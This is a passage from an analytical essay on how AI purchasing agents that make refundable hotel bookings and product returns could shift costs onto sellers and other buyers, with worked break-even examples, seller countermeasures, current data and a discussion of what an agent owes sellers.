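| Hotel's revenue | $20,000 | $14,500 |

The hotel loses $5,500, or $110 for each cancelled room. Of that, $4,000 comes from empty rooms and $1,500 goes to guests who book late, as a discount. Couples who found the hotel full may have gone to a competitor, so part of the loss may be another hotel's gain, unless agents had reserved its rooms too.

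To recover the $5,500 from the 50 couples who booked early, the hotel would have to charge them $310 each, and many would surely go elsewhere. It is more plausible that only ten couples would book a second room, in which case 90 couples would fill the hotel and ten rooms would come back late. At the same resale rate, the hotel would lose $1,100, or about $12 for each of the 90 couples, including the 80 who never booked a second room.

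The hotel could respond by overbooking. Fortune (2017) explains that hotels usually use past no-show rates to decide how many extra bookings to take, and that when they take too many, they have to find the guest a similar room elsewhere and pay for the journey. If this hotel knew that every couple held two rooms, it could safely accept 200 bookings. But if only 80% of couples did, those 200 bookings would come from 111 couples, and 11 of them would have no room. If the hotel planned for 80% but every couple held two, ten rooms would stay empty. It could also run out of one kind of bed. If each couple is equally likely to keep either room, an average of four couples in 100 would not get the kind they chose.

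Double bookings can also distort prices. Trusted Agents' *Free Cancellation Was Built for Humans* (2026), an advisory firm's forecast, describes a possible cycle. A hotel raises its prices after strong early bookings, then has to cut them when agents cancel. Other agents then cancel and rebook at the lower price. The firm has no data on agents doing this, but the first step is plausible even without agents. In Profitroom's Polish data, website bookings that guests later cancelled stayed in the system for 27 days on average, and the hotel counted them as demand all that time.

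### How sellers respond

A seller can raise the premium for flexibility, keep part of the payment, or make cancelling harder. All three raise the buyer's break-even point. If the seller keeps an amount k when the buyer cancels, the refundable version is cheaper on average when

p > (R − N)/(a × (R − k)).

The table applies this rule to a room that costs $200 refundable and $180 non-refundable. The first row assumes that someone cancels every unwanted booking in time.

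| Seller's response | Break-even rejection chance |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Raise the refundable price to $210 | 14% |
| Keep a $40 deposit | 12.5% |
| Set an earlier deadline, so guests cancel only 75% of unwanted bookings in time | 13% |
| All three | 24% |

At a 20% chance of rejection, the refundable room survives each measure alone but not all three together.

In 2017, Marriott and Hilton tightened their cancellation deadlines, requiring at least 48 hours' notice at many of their hotels. Requiring deposits is riskier for a hotel, and the trade site 4Hoteliers generally advises against it because it has seen deposits reduce bookings.

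In the National Retail Federation survey, 72% of merchants had started charging for at least one return method in the previous year. NTD's *Major Retailers Charging Shoppers Return Fees of up to $45* lists mail-in fees of $3.99 at H&M, $5 at American Eagle and $8 at JCPenney, while Target charges nothing. As in the earlier shoe example, a fee of a few dollars raises the break-even chance only slightly. But a $45 fee would make it pointless to pay $10 extra for a returnable $50 pair, because a return would recover only $5.

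Return fees can also hurt sellers, which probably limits their use. Among merchants that charge them, 53% reported fewer returns, but 47% reported more complaints and 37% said they had lost customers. Other merchants restrict returns without charging. According to Digital Transactions, several told the fraud-prevention company Riskified that they had cut the acceptable reasons for a return from more than ten to five, shortened the return period, and begun refusing opened items. Under that last rule, a buyer who has to open the box to check whether the product is right can no longer return it for a refund.

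Some sellers penalize individual customers for frequent returns. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2018 that Amazon had closed some customers' accounts for this reason. Suppose each cancellation carries a 2% risk of losing an account that is worth $500 to the user. That adds an expected $10 to the cost of cancelling and raises the break-even chance for the $200 room from 10% to 10.5%. An agent that cancels often would face a higher risk each time.

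Airlines have long restricted repeated holds. Their rules for travel agencies forbid duplicate bookings and *churning*, which means cancelling and rebooking the same seat to extend the payment deadline. American Airlines also defines "automated re-shopping", which shows that airlines are considering software too. An agent that can't renew a free hold has to pay or let the seat go, so free holds are less useful to a user who answers slowly.

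Kmiecik and Antonio suggest that hotels limit late price cuts, attach conditions to discounts and flag bookings that guests are likely to cancel and replace. Those bookings would be hard to flag because they looked much like the rest. They were for €132 a night, compared with €117 for other bookings, and guests made them 73 days ahead, compared with 62.

### No measured effect from AI agents yet

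As of early December 2026, no published evidence shows that AI agents have changed cancellation or return rates. Retailers' overall return rate fell slightly in 2025, from 16.9% in 2024, and hotel cancellation rates stabilised that year, according to Hospitality Today's *Domestic travel strengthens U.S. hotel demand in 2025*. Comparable totals for 2026 are not yet available.

Agents probably still buy too little to show up in such totals. EMARKETER's *Retailers hold AI commerce advantage over ChatGPT* (2026) forecasts $19.74 billion in sales through AI platforms this year. That is less than 0.4% of the annual sales implied by the National Retail Federation's figures, so even if customers returned all of it, the overall return rate would rise by about 0.3 percentage points. In March, Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported that Walmart's conversion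 rate was three times lower for purchases inside ChatGPT than when ChatGPT sent shoppers to its website. Only 2% to 12% of travellers are comfortable letting AI book or change a trip independently, according to Hospitality Today's *Building trust in agentic AI travel tools*.

Hotels may also have trouble noticing an effect. For example, *AI and Hotel Distribution in 2026* (The Hotel Blueprint, 2026) describes how Accor's app inside ChatGPT sends guests to Accor's own site to book. Unless the hotel records where the guest came from, it can't tell that booking from any other.

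The closest precedent is older software, such as Pruvo and Rebookey, that can automatically cancel a hotel room and book it again when the price falls. Kmiecik and Antonio looked for such rebookings by matching each cancelled reservation with a cheaper one at the same hotel, for the same arrival date and number of guests, made within a minute of the cancellation. These rebookings rose from 0.67% of reservations in 2022 to 1.09% in 2024. They cost the hotels €1.24 million over three years, or about €23 a night on each rebooked stay.

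The one-minute limit misses guests who take longer, so the true share is probably higher. Rebooking that quickly suggests software, though the records don't show who or what made each booking. Unlike the double bookings in the example, these cancellations left no room empty. They moved money from the hotel to the guest, or to a travel company that kept the saving. They suggest that automatic rebooking can remain rare for years, although a general-purpose agent would be easier to use than a specialized service.

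### Fewer returns through better matching

Agents could also reduce returns. Many shoppers already hedge by *bracketing*, or ordering several versions of an item and planning to send some back. Merchants told the National Retail Federation that 23% of purchases include a bracketed item. A person who orders three sizes of a shoe and keeps one returns two pairs. An agent that knows the user's usual size could order one pair and try again only if it doesn't fit. If each pair has a 20% chance of being rejected, the user returns an average of 0.25 pairs for each one kept. That average would reach two only if two-thirds of the pairs were rejected.

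To help shoppers choose the right size, 41% of surveyed retailers that see bracketing have added sizing information and 36% recommend sizes, for example with an AI tool. The survey doesn't report whether either reduced returns. An online marketplace executive told Riskified that bracketing is mostly a by-product of buying clothes online, which suggests that better information would help. But an agent can only match a purchase to what it knows about the buyer's needs, and the models in Matsnev's shop tests asked about at most 30% of unclear requests under ordinary instructions. An agent that guesses instead of asking might reduce bracketing but buy the wrong items itself.

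Agents also forget less. Trusted Agents points out that people hold back from booking several rooms partly because they worry about forgetting to cancel. An agent removes that worry, which could lead to more double bookings, but it could also turn some no-shows into cancellations that give the hotel time to resell the room.

### What an agent owes to sellers and other buyers

One view is that the agent owes its user the best lawful terms and owes the seller only honesty and payment. The seller wrote the refund policy and can change it. The agent doesn't know whether a hotel can resell a room, and if it quietly gives up a free second booking to help the hotel, it sacrifices the user's interests for a cause the user didn't choose. American law requires a human agent to act loyally for the person they represent, though it isn't settled how far this applies to software. Sellers also encourage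 some hedging. One expert told Hospitality Net that when hotels offer a room at several prices, guests who treat a booking as a placeholder are "responding rationally to a system that hotels helped create".

The opposing view is that the seller's permission isn't enough, because some of the burden falls on other travellers, who never agreed to it. Sellers also wrote these policies for people, who get tired of managing several bookings. Anthropic's constitution for Claude compares the model to a contractor who builds what clients want without breaking the safety codes that protect others. A second hotel booking breaks no such code, so the comparison doesn't settle whether an agent should make one.

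Comparing the size of the costs with the size of the savings is more helpful. In the hotel example, suppose each couple has an even chance of needing the second room, and the right room elsewhere would cost $40 more. Booking the second room then saves each couple $20 on average, but it costs the hotel $110. An agent that gave the hotel's loss even a fifth of the weight of its user's gain would not book it.

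A company that runs many agents has a reason to limit their hedging even if it cares only about its own users. If the hotel recovers its losses by raising everyone's price, and the company's users make up 20% of the guests, they pay $22 of each $110 loss, which is more than the $20 they gain. An agent with a single user has no such reason, because hedging less would barely affect the price. The decision therefore belongs more in company policy than in each agent's judgement.

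An ordinary refundable booking is much easier to defend. If there is a 20% chance that the user will cancel the $200 room at the last moment, the hotel earns $178 on average, compared with $180 at the non-refundable rate, so the guest's premium covers nearly all of the risk. Hedging is therefore objectionable mainly when the agent makes bookings it already knows it will cancel.

The agent can often avoid the conflict at little cost to its user. Asking about the beds costs the user $2 and leaves the second room on sale. If the agent learns three weeks ahead that the user doesn't want a refundable room it has booked, cancelling that day instead of on the last day costs the user nothing and saves the hotel about $110. The two duties conflict when the user benefits from the delay, such as when the agent keeps one room while it watches for a cheaper one. The agent could then cancel early by default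 and let users ask for the extra saving, within the seller's rules.
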